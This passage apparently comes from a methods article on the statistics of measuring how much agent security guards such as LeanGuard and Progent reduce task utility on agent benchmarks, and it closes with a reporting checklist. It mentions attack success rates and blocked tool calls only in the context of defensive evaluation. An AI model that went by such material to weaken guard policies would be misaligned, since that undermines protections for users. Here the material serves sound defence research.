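A test with little chance of detecting a loss will often find no significant difference. On τ²-bench, LeanGuard with feedback reduced utility by 1.8 points (p = 0.21). That p-value implies a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the data are compatible with anything between a gain of about 1 point and a loss of about 4.6. The range is probably wider, because five models attempted the same tasks.

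The size of an estimated loss is also a poor guide to its certainty. In tests by Du and colleagues, Progent lowered utility by 5.1 points on AgentDojo and 3.6 on DTap. Treating the runs with and without Progent as independent samples gives a 95% interval on AgentDojo from a gain of about 5 points to a loss of about 16. On DTap, which has many more tasks, the interval is a loss of about 1 to 6 points. The smaller loss is therefore better established. Pairing the runs by task would probably narrow both intervals.

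To show that a guard reduces utility little or not at all, researchers can use an equivalence test. They choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant and check whether the whole interval lies within that limit. LeanGuard's 90% interval, the usual choice for such tests, extends to a loss of about 4.2 points, so the guard would fail with a limit of 3 points and pass with a limit of 5. Researchers have to choose the limit before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick one that the guard passes.

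*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines such tests with a useful check that compares two samples from the same unchanged model. For guards, this would mean running the unguarded agent twice. If the two runs differ by 4 points, a similar difference between the guarded and unguarded agents is weak evidence of a utility cost.

Testing many rule sets raises the risk of finding a loss where none exists. If 13 rule sets with no utility cost each had a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant loss, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false result would be $1-0.95^{13}$, or about 49%. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test.

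### A reporting checklist

The most reliable comparison would adapt both rule sets to both benchmarks and run all four combinations. If that is too expensive, researchers can still publish enough detail for others to judge whether two results are comparable:

- Agent: use the same model version, prompt and tool descriptions with and without the guard, and run a new baseline.
- Tasks: state the benchmark version, use the same tasks in both conditions, and publish the outcome of every run so that others can pair and reweight the results.
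- Approvals: give both agents the same access to human approval, and state how often they used it.
- Response to blocks: keep the refusal message, the number of retries and the conditions for ending a run the same.
- Attack success: compare utility at equal attack success rates, using the same attacks. Fixed attacks can overstate protection.
- Task types: report losses separately for read tasks, write tasks and any other groups that the rules treat differently, with the number of tasks in each.
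- Blocked calls: state how many the intended policy authorized, how many it forbade and how many remain unclassified. Count restrictions and requests for approval separately.
- Uncertainty: give an interval for the utility cost that treats each task as a group, along with the number of runs and the largest loss that the researchers decided in advance to treat as unimportant.
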